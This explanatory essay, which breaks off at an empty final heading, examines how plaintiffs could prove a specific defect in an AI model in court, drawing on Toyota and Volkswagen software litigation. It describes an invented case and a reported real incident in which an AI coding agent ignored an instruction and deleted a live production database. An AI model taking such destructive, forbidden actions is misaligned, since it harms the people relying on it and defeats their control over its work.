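# Proving a specific AI defect in court with interpretability, training records and logs

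## What has to be proved when an AI model causes harm

Product liability law allows an injured person to recover damages from the company that made or sold a defective product. American courts developed it for machines, drugs and cars. Claimants now use it against the developers of AI models, the large trained programs behind chatbots and software agents, and this raises the question of what exactly was wrong with the model. Unlike a weak weld in a car, the defect may lie among billions of numbers that no engineer wrote by hand. Evidence of it has to come from records of what the model did, records of how the developer trained it, and interpretability, the methods researchers use to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

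According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, courts have not adopted any general theory of what a developer owes its users or what makes a model defective, and causation and proof remain central. In February 2026, the California Superior Court in San Francisco coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The National Law Review reports that the plaintiffs allege the chatbot reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts.

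### The deletion case

In an invented example, the deletion case, a firm uses an AI agent to look for duplicate entries in its customer records. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it run commands. The firm instructs the agent to delete nothing, but partway through the job the agent issues a command that erases the live customer database. The model's developer runs the model on its own servers. Another supplier wrote the agent software, which passes the firm's instructions to the model and carries out the model's commands. The firm sues the developer, claiming that the model was defective.

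Something close to this happened to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026 its founder described how a coding agent from Cursor had deleted the firm's entire production database in about nine seconds, as Leib reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). PocketOS later recovered its data. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it encountered a mismatch in its login credentials. According to Notebookcheck, it afterwards produced a text admitting that it had broken every safety rule in its instructions. The admission is of limited use as evidence because it is further output from the same model and does not establish why the model issued the command.

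The sentence "the model was defective" packs together at least five propositions, and the firm in the invented case could prove some of them and fail on the rest:

1. The act: this system, and not an employee or some other program, issued the command that erased the database.
2. The tendency: the system tends to issue such commands in such circumstances, even with an instruction against it.
3. The mechanism: an identified mechanism inside the model produces those commands.
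4. The training origin: an identified decision in training, such as a choice of data or of what behaviour to reward, produced the mechanism.
5. The safer alternative: the developer could have built the model or its safeguards differently, at acceptable cost, and so reduced the harm.

Proving that a system deleted a database does not prove that it tends to delete databases. The record of a single incident would look the same whether the system does this once in a million jobs or once in ten. A mechanism can also exist without having been active during the incident. Lawyers make a related distinction between general causation, whether a fault can cause this kind of harm at all, and specific causation, whether it caused this harm on this occasion. Evidence of a tendency mostly supports general causation. To prove specific causation, the firm has to connect the fault to the command that erased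 its data.

Not every case requires all five. Some claims succeed without a specific defect, meaning a fault that someone can identify and test. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California took that view in *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices* (2013), litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated on their own.

### What there is to examine

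A language model is a long calculation. Software turns the incoming text into numbers. These pass through many layers, each of which combines them with the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how the model turns input into output. The calculation produces a probability for every possible next fragment of text, written *p*(next fragment | *x*, *w*), where *x* is the text so far and *w* is the weights. The software then picks a fragment, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. An agent's command is a piece of this text that the agent software recognises and executes.

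Every customer on the same version of a model gets the same weights, so a fault in the weights is present for all of them. But because of the random choice, the same weights and text can lead to a deletion on one run and a harmless report on the next.

Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a particular input. If the weights are like a circuit's wiring, activations are like the currents running through it. They are lost after the calculation unless the system saves them, but someone who has the weights and the exact input can recompute them, at least approximately. Interpretability researchers study both weights and activations. For example, a researcher might look for a pattern in the activations that appears when the model handles a prohibition, then test whether changing that pattern changes what the model does.

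Two kinds of record are kept outside the model. An inference log (inference means running a trained model) records what a deployed model received, produced and did, and the version and settings in use. Training-data provenance records which data a developer trained a model on, where the data came from and when it was used. In the invented case, the log is the most direct evidence of the act, while any argument about the training origin depends on provenance.

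Baker and Hobart (2025), in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for American judges, caution that machines do not learn as people do and that their learning is generally statistical. They add that people select and define the data on which a system trains. A court can therefore examine how a defect originated in training, because people chose the data and methods that produced the weights, even though nobody wrote the weights by hand.

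### Where the fault can sit

Before the firm blames the model's weights it has to exclude simpler explanations, of which there are two main families.

One kind of defect is an ordinary bug, an error in code or configuration that makes software depart from what its programmers meant. AI services run plenty of conventional code around the model's weights, and that code can have such bugs. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by Anthropic in September 2025, describes three infrastructure bugs that had degraded the answers of its Claude models over the preceding weeks. A routing error sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. A misconfiguration on some servers corrupted the choice of text fragments, so an English question could draw an answer with stray Thai or Chinese characters in it. The third bug was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions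 for a chip, and it sometimes made the system drop the most probable next fragment. The weights had not changed, and engineers could trace each problem to a particular piece of software or configuration and correct it. A plaintiff harmed by a bug like these would have a specific defect of a familiar kind to show the court.

The other family of faults is in the software that connects a model to a customer's systems. In the invented case, the agent software might have cut off the end of a long set of instructions, so that the model never received "delete nothing". Or it might have labelled the live database as a disposable copy. The model would then have produced a reasonable command from false information. This software also contains ordinary bugs, but here it belongs to a different company, so the firm may have sued the wrong defendant.

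If the instruction reached the model intact, the description of the database was correct and the servers worked as intended, but the model still produced the deletion command, the firm has an emergent model failure. This is harmful behaviour that arises from training and that no one wrote into the system as an instruction or line of code. The National Law Review expects developers to use this in their defence, perhaps by arguing that AI products do not fit the usual analysis of design defects because no one can link a specific output to specific programming. That is fair as far as lines of code go, but the weights, the training data and the training method are also specific things in which a fault could exist. It is harder to say whether current methods can find the fault, and with what confidence.

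### What counts as a defect in law

American courts take many of their product liability terms from the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of the common law, which bind a court only once it adopts them. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a torts textbook chapter, reprints the main provisions. Section 402A of the Second Restatement (1965), which the great majority of states have adopted, makes the seller of an unreasonably dangerous defective product liable even after taking all possible care. The Third Restatement (1998) divides defects into three types.

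A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design. A design defect is in the design itself, so every copy has it. Under the Third Restatement, a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided foreseeable risks of harm and its omission left the product not reasonably safe. The same test applies to warning defects, with reasonable instructions or warnings in place of the alternative design.

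What a plaintiff has to prove depends on whether the alleged defect is in manufacturing or design. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), which CALI excerpts, a man lost control of a nearly new pickup truck whose rear axle had come apart. He blamed a manufacturing defect, while Ford said the axle broke because he hit two parked cars and a kerb. A jury found for the driver, but the Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jury that a manufacturing defect requires a deviation from the maker's specifications or planned output. The court reasoned that without this instruction, jurors might find Ford liable for a design defect without the proof of a safer alternative design that Texas law requires. The court also held that in Texas, a product's failure alone generally does not prove a defect. The plaintiff has to identify the specific defect with competent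 evidence and rule out other possible causes.

An emergent failure fits the category of design defects better than that of manufacturing defects. Every copy of the weights is the same, and the copy that erased the firm's database in the invented case was the model the developer meant to ship. The firm could still argue that there was a manufacturing defect because a model that ignores a plain prohibition departs from its "planned output", particularly if the developer had published a specification promising that the model would obey such instructions. That argument is not frivolous, but it would turn nearly every bad output into a manufacturing defect and erase the distinction that *Ledesma* protects. An infrastructure bug that hits only some servers fits the manufacturing category much better. For a failure-to-warn claim, the firm would have to show that the developer could foresee such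 deletions and that a reasonable warning would have reduced or avoided the risk, for instance by leading customers not to give the model the power to delete data.

Courts use two main tests for a design defect, and the Supreme Court of California explained both in *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994). The plaintiff broke both ankles when her Camaro collided with another car. A wheel broke loose in the collision, and the floor beneath the pedals crumpled upward. She blamed the crumpled floor for her injuries, while General Motors blamed the force of the collision.

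Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product, in a foreseeable use, turns out to be less safe than ordinary consumers would expect. Jurors apply their own experience, and the maker cannot defend the design with expert evidence about its relative risks and benefits. The test can help a plaintiff who cannot identify the specific defect, because circumstantial evidence may be enough even when the accident itself makes identification impossible. Under the risk-benefit test (many courts say risk-utility), a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The jury may consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was mechanically feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for the product and the consumer.

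The Supreme Court of California reserved the consumer expectations test for cases in which everyday experience permits a conclusion about minimum safety. The plaintiff's theory depended on how obscure components behaved in a particular collision, so the trial judge should not have offered the jury that test. The court let her $1.65 million award stand because the error had made no difference. Complexity alone does not rule out the test. The opinion discusses an earlier case about a loading-dock plate that suddenly flew apart, in which an appeal court thought jurors with no knowledge of such equipment could still see that it had failed to meet anyone's expectations.

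A court could apply either test to the hypothetical deletion case. Most people would expect software to follow an instruction not to delete anything, and a jury wouldn't need an expert to tell it so. But if the firm blames a mechanism in the weights and a decision in training, its case depends on technical detail, and a court following *Soule* would probably apply the risk-benefit test.

There the parties argue mainly over the safer alternative design. The Camaro plaintiff's experts pointed to the Ford Mustang, whose frame limited how far a loose wheel could travel. General Motors answered that the Mustang's arrangement did not suit the Camaro's overall design and was not distinctly safer in every kind of collision. If a plaintiff proposed different training, or a required confirmation before any deletion, an AI developer could similarly argue that the change would have made the agent worse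 at legitimate work or moved the risk elsewhere. Many states require the plaintiff to show a reasonable alternative design, others weigh risk against utility without requiring one, and some let plaintiffs rely on consumer expectations.

The defect must also have caused the harm. *Soule* holds that a maker is not liable for injuries the collision would have caused without the defect, because the defect was not a substantial factor in them. So if the agent software in the invented case would have wiped the database whatever command the model sent, proving a flaw in the model would not help the firm.

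All of this assumes that an AI model is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss a design-defect claim over a chatbot. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, read the decision as treating the chatbot as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. According to Mondaq, the product question was still open when the claims went forward, and the case settled before the court reached the merits. It is safer to read *Garcia* as showing little more than that such a claim can survive an early motion. Ulmer and colleagues also note that courts can avoid ruling on software in general by considering each feature separately, judging a default setting or a recommendation algorithm much as they would judge a guardrail. A firm whose database was erased faces a further difficulty,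 because section 402A covers physical harm to people or property, and it is arguable whether lost data qualifies. It would be wise to plead breach of contract and negligence as well.

### How sure the court has to be

In an American civil case, the plaintiff must prove each element of the claim by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that each element is more likely than not to be true. The claim fails if any one element is not proved, as *Product Liability and Safety* (Keenan, Graham and Berglund, 2026) explains. Some states require stronger proof for punitive damages, such as "clear and convincing evidence". In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The same findings about a model could therefore support a damages award but fall well short of supporting a conviction.

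Suppose the evidence makes each of the five propositions 80 percent likely, and the propositions are independent. The probability that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Courts apply the "more likely than not" standard to each element separately instead of multiplying the probabilities, so a plaintiff can win even though, on this arithmetic, at least one proposition is probably false. Legal scholars call this the conjunction problem. It matters less in practice than the figure suggests, because the propositions support one another. For example, a convincing demonstration of the mechanism also makes the tendency more credible. The problem is still a good reason for a plaintiff to plead only the propositions that the claim requires.

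### Getting an expert's findings heard

Jurors cannot read a model's weights, so expert witnesses will have to present the evidence for most of the five propositions. The judge first decides whether that evidence is admissible, meaning that the jury may hear it. Whether it is sufficient to win the case is decided later. In the invented case, an engineer's opinion about the agent's tendency to delete might be admissible, but the firm could still lose without proof that the developer had a safer design available.

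In federal courts Rule 702 governs the admissibility of expert testimony. Under the version in force since December 2023, printed in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2023), a witness may qualify as an expert by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The side offering the witness must then show the court that it is more likely than not that:

- (a) the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
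- (b) the testimony rests on enough facts or data;
- (c) the expert arrived at it by principles and methods that are themselves reliable; and
- (d) the expert's opinion "reflects a reliable application" of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

The 2023 amendment added the words "more likely than not" to the rule, though the standard is older. Many judges had left weak data and misapplied methods for the jury to weigh, even though the rule already made adequate data and reliable application conditions of admission. The amendment also shifted the focus of (d) from whether the expert had applied the methods reliably to the opinion itself. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by the rules committee's reporter, traces the work to concern about forensic experts, who routinely claimed more certainty than their methods could support. The committee considered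 banning overstatement outright, but the Justice Department objected, as did members who expected constant disputes over experts' wording, and the committee settled for the subtler wording.

A judge can admit an expert's opinion without deciding that it is correct. The committee's notes in the U.S. Code quote an appeals court's statement that the reliability standard is lower than "the merits standard of correctness", and a judge may admit experts from both sides who contradict each other. Once the judge finds an opinion reliable enough, the opposing side can challenge its remaining weaknesses in cross-examination.

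For judging reliability, courts still start from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the US Supreme Court made trial judges the gatekeepers of scientific testimony. The notes list five factors from that decision:

- whether anyone can test the technique or theory, or has tested it;
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential rate of error;
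- whether standards and controls exist for its use, and whether practitioners maintain them;
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.

No single factor is decisive, and the list is not exhaustive. Judges also ask whether the expert's opinions grew out of research independent of the lawsuit and account for obvious alternative explanations, and whether the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide. In *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court extended the gatekeeping duty to technical and other specialised testimony, so it covers engineers as well as scientists. Some state courts keep the older test from *Frye v. United States* (1923). Keenan and colleagues note that this test depends on general acceptance among experts in the field and usually excludes experimental methods.

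## Software faults that experts found by reading the program

Federal judges applied these rules to faulty software years before anyone sued over a chatbot. In the Toyota acceleration litigation, the plaintiffs' experts could read the source code, the text that programmers write, which has no equivalent in a language model's weights. The experts spent about eighteen months with Toyota's code and found many faults, but had far more trouble showing that any of them had caused a particular crash.

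### How the throttle could stick open

The throttle is the valve that lets air into a petrol engine and so controls its power. In the 2005 Toyota Camry, software read the position of the accelerator pedal, calculated how far the throttle should open and commanded a motor to move it. Michael Barr, a software engineer hired by plaintiffs' lawyers, explained the design to an Oklahoma jury in 2013. His slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, describe 24 small programs, or tasks, that should all have been running whenever the engine was.

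The litigants called the most important of the program's tasks Task X. Every few milliseconds it calculated the throttle angle and stored the number in memory. A separate motor-control task read the number and moved the throttle to match. Task X also contained all five fail-safe modes that should have limited the engine's power when something went wrong.

The operating system, which divided the processor's time among tasks, kept a table in memory with one bit (a 0 or 1) for each task. If a hardware glitch or a bug elsewhere in the program flipped Task X's bit, the operating system would stop running Task X, a failure engineers call task death. The motor-control task would keep using the last throttle angle Task X had calculated, so moving the accelerator pedal would have no effect. If the same corruption also overwrote that angle in memory, the throttle could open without the driver doing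 anything.

Toyota had built in several layers of protection, and Barr found a gap in each:

- The software kept a second copy of many important numbers, so that a mismatch would reveal corruption. It kept no second copy of the task table or of the throttle angle.
- The fail-safe modes were inside Task X, so they died with it.
- A watchdog timer, which restarts a processor when its software stops checking in, could not detect the death of most tasks.
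- A second chip compared brake signals with the main processor's behaviour. If the driver pressed or released the brake after Task X died, this chip would cut the throttle to idle about a fifth of a second later. If the driver's foot was already on the brake, nothing would happen until the driver lifted it completely.

Barr also identified ways that memory could become corrupted, including stack overflow. The stack is the region of memory where running functions keep temporary data, and if it fills up, new data overwrites whatever lies beyond it. Barr calculated that the Camry's stack could become 94 percent full, compared with the 41 percent Toyota had reported to NASA. His figure did not include the additional space that functions calling themselves could use.

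### What NASA could not find

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car-safety regulator, had asked NASA's engineers for help. The two agencies published their reports in February 2011. Ray LaHood, then Secretary of Transportation, announced that there was "no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas" (quoted in Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert*, 2013).

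Barr (2013) writes in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* that NASA never ruled out software as the cause, but only failed to find a specific defect that caused the acceleration. NASA had said such a defect would have to open the throttle without the driver, keep fuel and ignition working normally, and escape every fail-safe. Barr believed his team had found one. His seven engineers had more time than NASA and looked at more of the code, including the operating system's internals and the program on the second chip, which NASA never received. They also ran parts of the main program in a simulator.

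Barr says NASA also worked from wrong information. It believed that the software always kept second copies of critical numbers and that the main processor's memory had hardware to detect and correct flipped bits. The 2005 Camry had no such hardware. Barr was a paid expert for one side, but his account shows how an investigation can miss a fault by relying on the manufacturer's description of its product.

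### What the vehicle tests supported

To supplement the code reading, Steven Loudon, another of the plaintiffs' experts, tested real Camrys by making software tasks die while the car was running. In one test, the task died with the cruise control set to 68 miles per hour. The car accelerated for 30 seconds, passing 90, and no fail-safe acted. In another, the car held about 45 miles per hour for more than 30 seconds while the accelerator pedal did nothing, because the brake had been lightly on when the task died.

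Barr's slides combine these results with tests by Toyota's expert, Ashish Arora. For 15 of the 24 tasks, the task's death went undetected in at least one vehicle test. The watchdog caught only one. Each task can be alive or dead, so there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible combinations. Each combination can occur in thousands of states of the car, so nobody could test them all.

These are good tests of what happens after a task dies. But the engineers killed the task themselves in every test, so the results do not show how often tasks die on the road, or that one ever has. A participant in the mailing-list discussion *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)* accepted that the cruise-control test exposed a bug that needed fixing, but found it very hard to see how the scenario was relevant to the crash before the Oklahoma jury.

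### The St. John ruling

The most detailed judicial discussion of this evidence came in a different case. In April 2009, Ida St. John stopped her 2005 Camry at a stop sign in front of a school in Georgia. She testified that when she took her foot off the brake, the car "just went wild". It crossed the school grounds and hit a brick column at the gymnasium entrance. Her estate later sued Toyota.

On 7 October 2013, Judge James Selna of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California ruled on sixteen motions to exclude expert testimony. Besides Barr and Loudon, the plaintiff's experts included Philip Koopman, a professor of computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, and the engineers Carl Muckenhirn, Nigel Jones and Marthinus van Schoor. The table gives the rulings that matter most for software.

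| Opinion | Ruling | Judge's reason |
|---|---|---|
| A "full-throttle bug" could open the throttle from idle (Muckenhirn, Barr) | Excluded | The bug was testable and nobody had tested it |
| Memory corruption can make a stationary car accelerate (Muckenhirn) | Admitted | It built on Barr's admissible work, and Georgia law does not require a specific defect |
| Task death, its causes and its possible effects (Barr, Jones) | Admitted | The experts had reviewed and tested the code |
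| The death of Task X in particular (Barr) | Excluded | It did not fit the facts of this crash |
| Partial task death (Barr) | Excluded | Barr's report had not disclosed it |
| How the fail-safes could have failed to engage (Barr) | Admitted | St. John may never have fully released the brake for the fifth of a second required |
| One converter chip was a single point of failure (Koopman, Muckenhirn) | Admitted | It bore on whether the design was reasonable, and arbitrary failures of this kind are not testable |
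| Toyota's coding standards or development process were inadequate (Jones, van Schoor, Loudon) | Admitted | Georgia weighs a design's risks against its utility |
| A brake override acting on the throttle itself was available (van Schoor, Loudon) | Admitted | It was evidence of a safer alternative design |
| Software caused this crash (Barr, Jones, Loudon) | Excluded | The link was too tenuous |

The full-throttle bug was the only fault the experts had identified exactly. Muckenhirn had found that in certain circumstances the program would reset the target throttle angle from about 6.5 degrees, its idle position, to 84 degrees, which is wide open. That would have explained a car suddenly accelerating from a stop sign. Bronstad (2013), in *Toyota Attacks Alleged Evidence of Accelerator Software Bug*, reported that Toyota moved in August to strike Barr's report on the bug as an improper new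 theory, and the judge struck it. He then barred every expert from mentioning the bug, because Muckenhirn had agreed in his deposition that it was feasible to trigger the bug and test whether the fail-safe limits its effect. The judge thought the experts had found the bug too late to run this test.

The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California let the jury hear about memory corruption in general but not about the one specific bug, based on whether each theory could be tested. Experts had to test a hypothesis if they could, but the court would not fault them "for failing to test the untestable", such as when an arbitrary failure is impossible to reproduce or there are too many combinations to try.

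Testing does not guarantee that a court will admit an expert's opinion either. In *Belville et al v. Ford Motor Company*, a similar case about electronic throttles, tests were central to the opinions of the plaintiffs' experts, but the court found the tests flawed. The only peer-reviewed publication the experts relied on was written by one of them, and NHTSA and NASA had concluded that its theory lacked real-world evidence.

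The ruling on Task X, made in a footnote, is perhaps the most useful one for anyone proposing a mechanism. Barr theorized that when Task X dies, the throttle freezes in its current position. St. John's car had been standing still with the throttle at idle, so freezing it there would not have made the car accelerate. Under the ruling, Barr could explain that task death produces unpredictable results, but could not offer a mechanism that contradicted the driver's own account.

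On causation, the judge accepted that the experts had reliably identified many factors that could have caused the collision, alone or together. But he held that this testimony could not close "the evidentiary gap between mere possibility and a reasonable certainty of cause", and no expert could tell the jury that software had caused the crash.

Even so, the judge refused to dismiss the design-defect claim. Toyota argued that the estate could not identify a precise defect or produce physical evidence of one. The judge answered that the engine computer did not record its own software failures. If it had, an empty record would have supported Toyota, but without a record, he wrote, the lack of evidence was "merely inconclusive". He compared the case to one in which a Georgia court had allowed circumstantial proof after a tyre blowout destroyed the part of the tyre that contained the alleged defect.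 No Georgia court had clearly extended that reasoning to design defects, so he relied on a prediction that the state's highest court would.

St. John's testimony was therefore central. If jurors believed that she had not pressed the accelerator, they would have found a malfunction and ruled out the main rival explanation. A malfunction can sometimes support a finding of defect by itself. The estate also had evidence of two safer designs, the brake override and brakes that would keep their power assistance when the throttle was open. The failure-to-warn claim also survived, but the negligence claim did not, and neither did the manufacturing-defect claim, which the estate was no longer pursuing.

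### What the Oklahoma jury heard

Seventeen days after that ruling, an Oklahoma jury returned a verdict against Toyota in *Bookout v. Toyota* (Dunn, 2013, *Toyota's killer firmware*). In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in her 2005 Camry when, by her account, she could not stop it. The car ran down the exit ramp, crossed the road at the bottom and hit an embankment. The crash injured Bookout and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz.

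Barr did tell this jury that software had probably caused the crash. He said that Task X had more likely than not died undetected, but conceded that he could not identify the specific software defects with complete certainty. He reached his conclusion partly by ruling out other causes. Photographs showed no floor mat trapping the pedal, inspections had found no mechanical fault, there was testimony that the driver was alert and braking, and the car should have stopped sooner if the throttle had been closed. As in St. John, he attributed the lack of direct evidence to the software's design, because restarting the car erased all trace of the problem.

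The facts of Bookout's case fit his theory better than those of St. John's, because Bookout's car was already moving and a throttle could in principle have frozen open. Toyota argued that Bookout had pumped the accelerator by mistake and braked too late, according to slides on the litigation by Koopman (2014), who testified for the plaintiffs about Toyota's safety engineering.

The plaintiffs also had physical evidence. Bookout had pulled the parking brake, and one rear tyre left a skid mark 150 feet long. Her lawyer, Graham Esdale, later partly credited the mark for the verdict. It is strong evidence that she was trying to stop the car, but weaker evidence about which pedal her foot was on.

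The jury awarded $1.5 million for each victim, a total of $3 million, and found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard", which made punitive damages possible. Toyota settled for an undisclosed sum before the jury could decide on them, so no appeal court reviewed Barr's opinion on causation. Barr pointed out that this was the first jury to hear evidence about defects in Toyota's software.

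### The dispute over Barr's inference

Some engineers who found the criticism of Toyota's code persuasive were less sure that the code had caused the crash. In November 2013, a contributor to the mailing-list thread *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota* wrote that there were plausible ways for the software to cause unintended acceleration, but no evidence directly linking them to Bookout's crash. The contributor asked whether that was a fair summary.

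David Cummings developed this objection in a peer-reviewed IEEE article in December 2016, and returned to it in a column. Cummings (2017), in *Why every embedded software developer should care about the Toyota verdict*, concludes that the jury got it wrong. By his analysis, three things had to happen together:

- A: corruption flipped the bit that kept Task X alive.
- B: the stored throttle angle was large at that moment.
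- C: the brake check on the second chip failed to act.

The probability of all three is P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). Cummings thought the plaintiffs had given no evidence that any of these factors was more than tiny.

A small product of probabilities does not refute Barr's explanation on its own, because drivers also rarely keep pressing the wrong pedal all the way down a ramp, as Toyota's explanation requires. Since one of these rare events had happened, the court had to weigh them against each other.

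Cummings's more damaging argument depends on where the driver's foot was. If Bookout was pressing the accelerator when Task X died, pressing the brake afterwards would have triggered the check and returned the throttle to idle. If she was already braking, she had lifted her foot from the accelerator first, so Task X had probably returned the throttle to idle before it died, and the throttle would have frozen there. If her foot was on neither pedal, the throttle could have been open only if the task died within a very short interval. Bookout had testified that she braked to take the exit, and Barr said the acceleration began on the ramp.

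Barr's fallback argument was that a single corruption can damage several places in memory, so one event might both kill the task and open the throttle. Cummings replied that nobody had identified a bug that did this or shown that the two places were near each other. He disclosed that several car manufacturers had hired his company after he reviewed the trial materials.

Koopman published a rebuttal, and other safety engineers took his side. In *Koopman replies to concerns over Toyota UA case*, a mailing-list thread from December 2017, one of them observed that Toyota had every opportunity to attack the evidence in detail at trial but did not. Ladkin (2017), in the same thread, had no doubt that Cummings's arguments were poor. Toyota's failure to challenge the evidence in detail is a fair reason to think that the jury decided reasonably on what it heard. It does not show that Task X died,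 or that the throttle was open when it did. Cummings has the stronger argument on that point, and the case that the safety system was badly designed is much stronger than the case that this particular chain of events occurred.

Koopman told the jury that, academically, the right number of global variables, stored values that any part of a program can change, is zero, and that Toyota's 10,000 or so were unsafe. Cummings counted at least 68 in 8,552 lines of code from Koopman's own university project, or about 7,950 per million lines, which is not far from Toyota's rate. The comparison is a little unfair because a research project is not a throttle controller, but it shows that a jury can learn little from a large count without a figure for comparable software that works.

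### When the program contains the condition

Reading a program can prove much more when the fault is a rule that someone wrote, as in the Volkswagen emissions scandal. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with a defeat device, software that made the emission controls work fully during official tests and less well on the road. Volkswagen admitted it, and Contag and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, then worked out how the device operated from the cars' firmware, the machine code stored in the engine computer.

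An official test follows a fixed schedule of speeds, so the distance a car will have covered at each moment is known in advance. Volkswagen's software compared the car's actual distance with limits stored around those schedules. If *d*(*t*) is the distance covered after *t* seconds, the condition had roughly this form:

*lower limit*(*t*) ≤ *d*(*t*) ≤ *upper limit*(*t*)

While the condition held, the engine ran in a cleaner mode. Once the car went outside the limits, the software switched to a mode that emitted more nitrogen oxides. The researchers then searched about 900 firmware images automatically and found a potential defeat device in more than 400.

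The Camry code made a failure possible, but to explain a crash, an expert also had to assume the corruption of a particular piece of memory, which nobody had observed and which left no trace. The Volkswagen code didn't depend on such an accident, because it compared the car's movements with a laboratory's schedule on every trip. Anyone who knows the limits used in that comparison and the car's movements can predict which mode the engine will be in, then drive the car and measure whether the prediction is right. It is also hard to think of an innocent reason for a road car to make this comparison. The firmware could not show who had ordered the function, and an investigator would still have to check that a given car's settings had switched it on.

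### Applying this to a model's internals

An expert on a language model will usually have less to read than Barr did but will be able to test more. Suppose the firm's expert in the invented deletion case finds a feature, a pattern in the activations taken to represent one concept, and says it made the agent disregard the instruction to delete nothing. Anyone with the weights can test this by suppressing the feature and running the model again. If the expert had not tried this, a judge following the St. John ruling would have good reason to exclude the opinion. It will be hard to argue that a system is untestable when it can be run thousands of times, unless the developer has discarded the version involved.

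The test also has to fit the incident. An expert could force a deletion by artificially strengthening some feature, much as Loudon killed a task in a moving Camry, but this would show only what happens if the model enters that state. The expert would still need evidence that the model was in that state during the incident. The footnote on Task X is a reason for caution here too. If the proposed mechanism makes models lose track of instructions in very long texts, but the log shows that the text was short, the mechanism doesn't explain the incident.

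Judge Selna was lenient about circumstantial proof largely because the Camry did not record its failures. A court might be just as lenient when a developer's agent keeps no logs. Where full logs exist, a court would probably ask for more proof, and a log with no sign of the alleged failure would help the developer.

Criticism of how the developer trained and tested the model would serve the same purpose as coding standards did in St. John. It can help show that the design was unreasonable, but not what caused a particular deletion.

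Evidence as direct as that in the Volkswagen case is most likely to come from the ordinary software around the model, such as a written rule that skips the confirmation step for certain commands. To make a comparable case from the model's weights, an expert would have to show by experiment which inputs activate a mechanism and what the model does when that mechanism is active, then predict the model's behaviour on untested inputs.

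## When the cause inside the machine need not be shown

A claimant has to decide early whether to look for a specific defect. An identified fault is the strongest evidence that a product was defective, but finding one takes access to the product, expensive experts and a lot of time. The claimant may still fail to link the fault to the accident, as happened in the St. John case. The claimant can instead prove that the product malfunctioned and ask the court to infer a defect. This is cheaper and needs less access, but courts allow the inference only under certain conditions, and a claimant who wins this way may never learn what was wrong.

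### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

American lawyers call this inference the malfunction doctrine. Under section 3 of the Third Restatement, a jury may infer that a defect caused the harm, without proof of a specific defect, if the incident was "of a kind that ordinarily occurs as a result of product defect" and did not result solely from causes other than a defect present at the time of sale.

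The doctrine grew out of an older rule in negligence law, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In the 1863 English case that gave the rule its name, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, who could not find out how it happened. The court let the jury infer negligence.

In *Coates v. Ford Motor Company* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, listed evidence that can support the same kind of inference about a product, including the malfunction itself, how soon it happened after the plaintiff got the product, similar accidents, expert testimony about possible causes, and the elimination of other explanations. The doctrine replaces only direct proof of the defect, so the plaintiff must still prove damages and proximate cause, meaning a close enough legal connection between the defect and the injury.

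The Second Circuit's decision in *Jarvis v. Ford Motor Company* (2002) shows how much a plaintiff can prove with this inference. In 1991 Kathleen Jarvis started her six-day-old Ford Aerostar van in her driveway with one foot lightly on the brake. She testified that the engine revved, the van took off, and pumping the brake with both feet did not stop it. The van travelled about 330 feet and overturned in a ditch, and she suffered a head injury that kept her from returning to her job. Ford said she had pressed the accelerator by mistake.

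Five other Aerostar owners testified about similar incidents, and the jury learned that Ford had received reports of sudden acceleration in 560 Aerostars. Jarvis's engineering expert, Samuel Sero, proposed that two simultaneous electrical faults had made the cruise control open the throttle. He reproduced the effect on a model of the circuit but had no physical evidence that it had happened in her van. He said such faults could occur without leaving a trace. A 1989 government report had called that combination of faults "virtually impossible". Ford also argued that a mechanical valve would have shut off the cruise control as soon as she braked.

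The jury found Ford negligent and 65 percent responsible. The trial judge overturned the verdict because Jarvis had not shown that Sero's faults were likely to occur, but the Second Circuit reinstated it. Under New York law, a plaintiff does not have to prove a specific defect if the product's performance supports the inference that it had one. Jurors who believed that Jarvis's feet were on the brake could find that the van had malfunctioned and reject Ford's explanation. Sero's testimony showed that the malfunction was physically possible and that a switch costing a few dollars could have prevented it. Even if sudden acceleration was very rare, a jury could find it unreasonable to leave out such a cheap precaution against a catastrophe.

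The judges added that Jarvis would have needed more scientific evidence that the van had accelerated by itself if rescuers had found her unconscious, with no memory of the accident and no witnesses. In the invented deletion case, a complete log could serve the same purpose as Jarvis's testimony by showing that the instruction to delete nothing reached the model and that the model issued the deletion command anyway. Without a log, the firm could show that the database was erased, but there would be several possible causes.

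### When the product still exists

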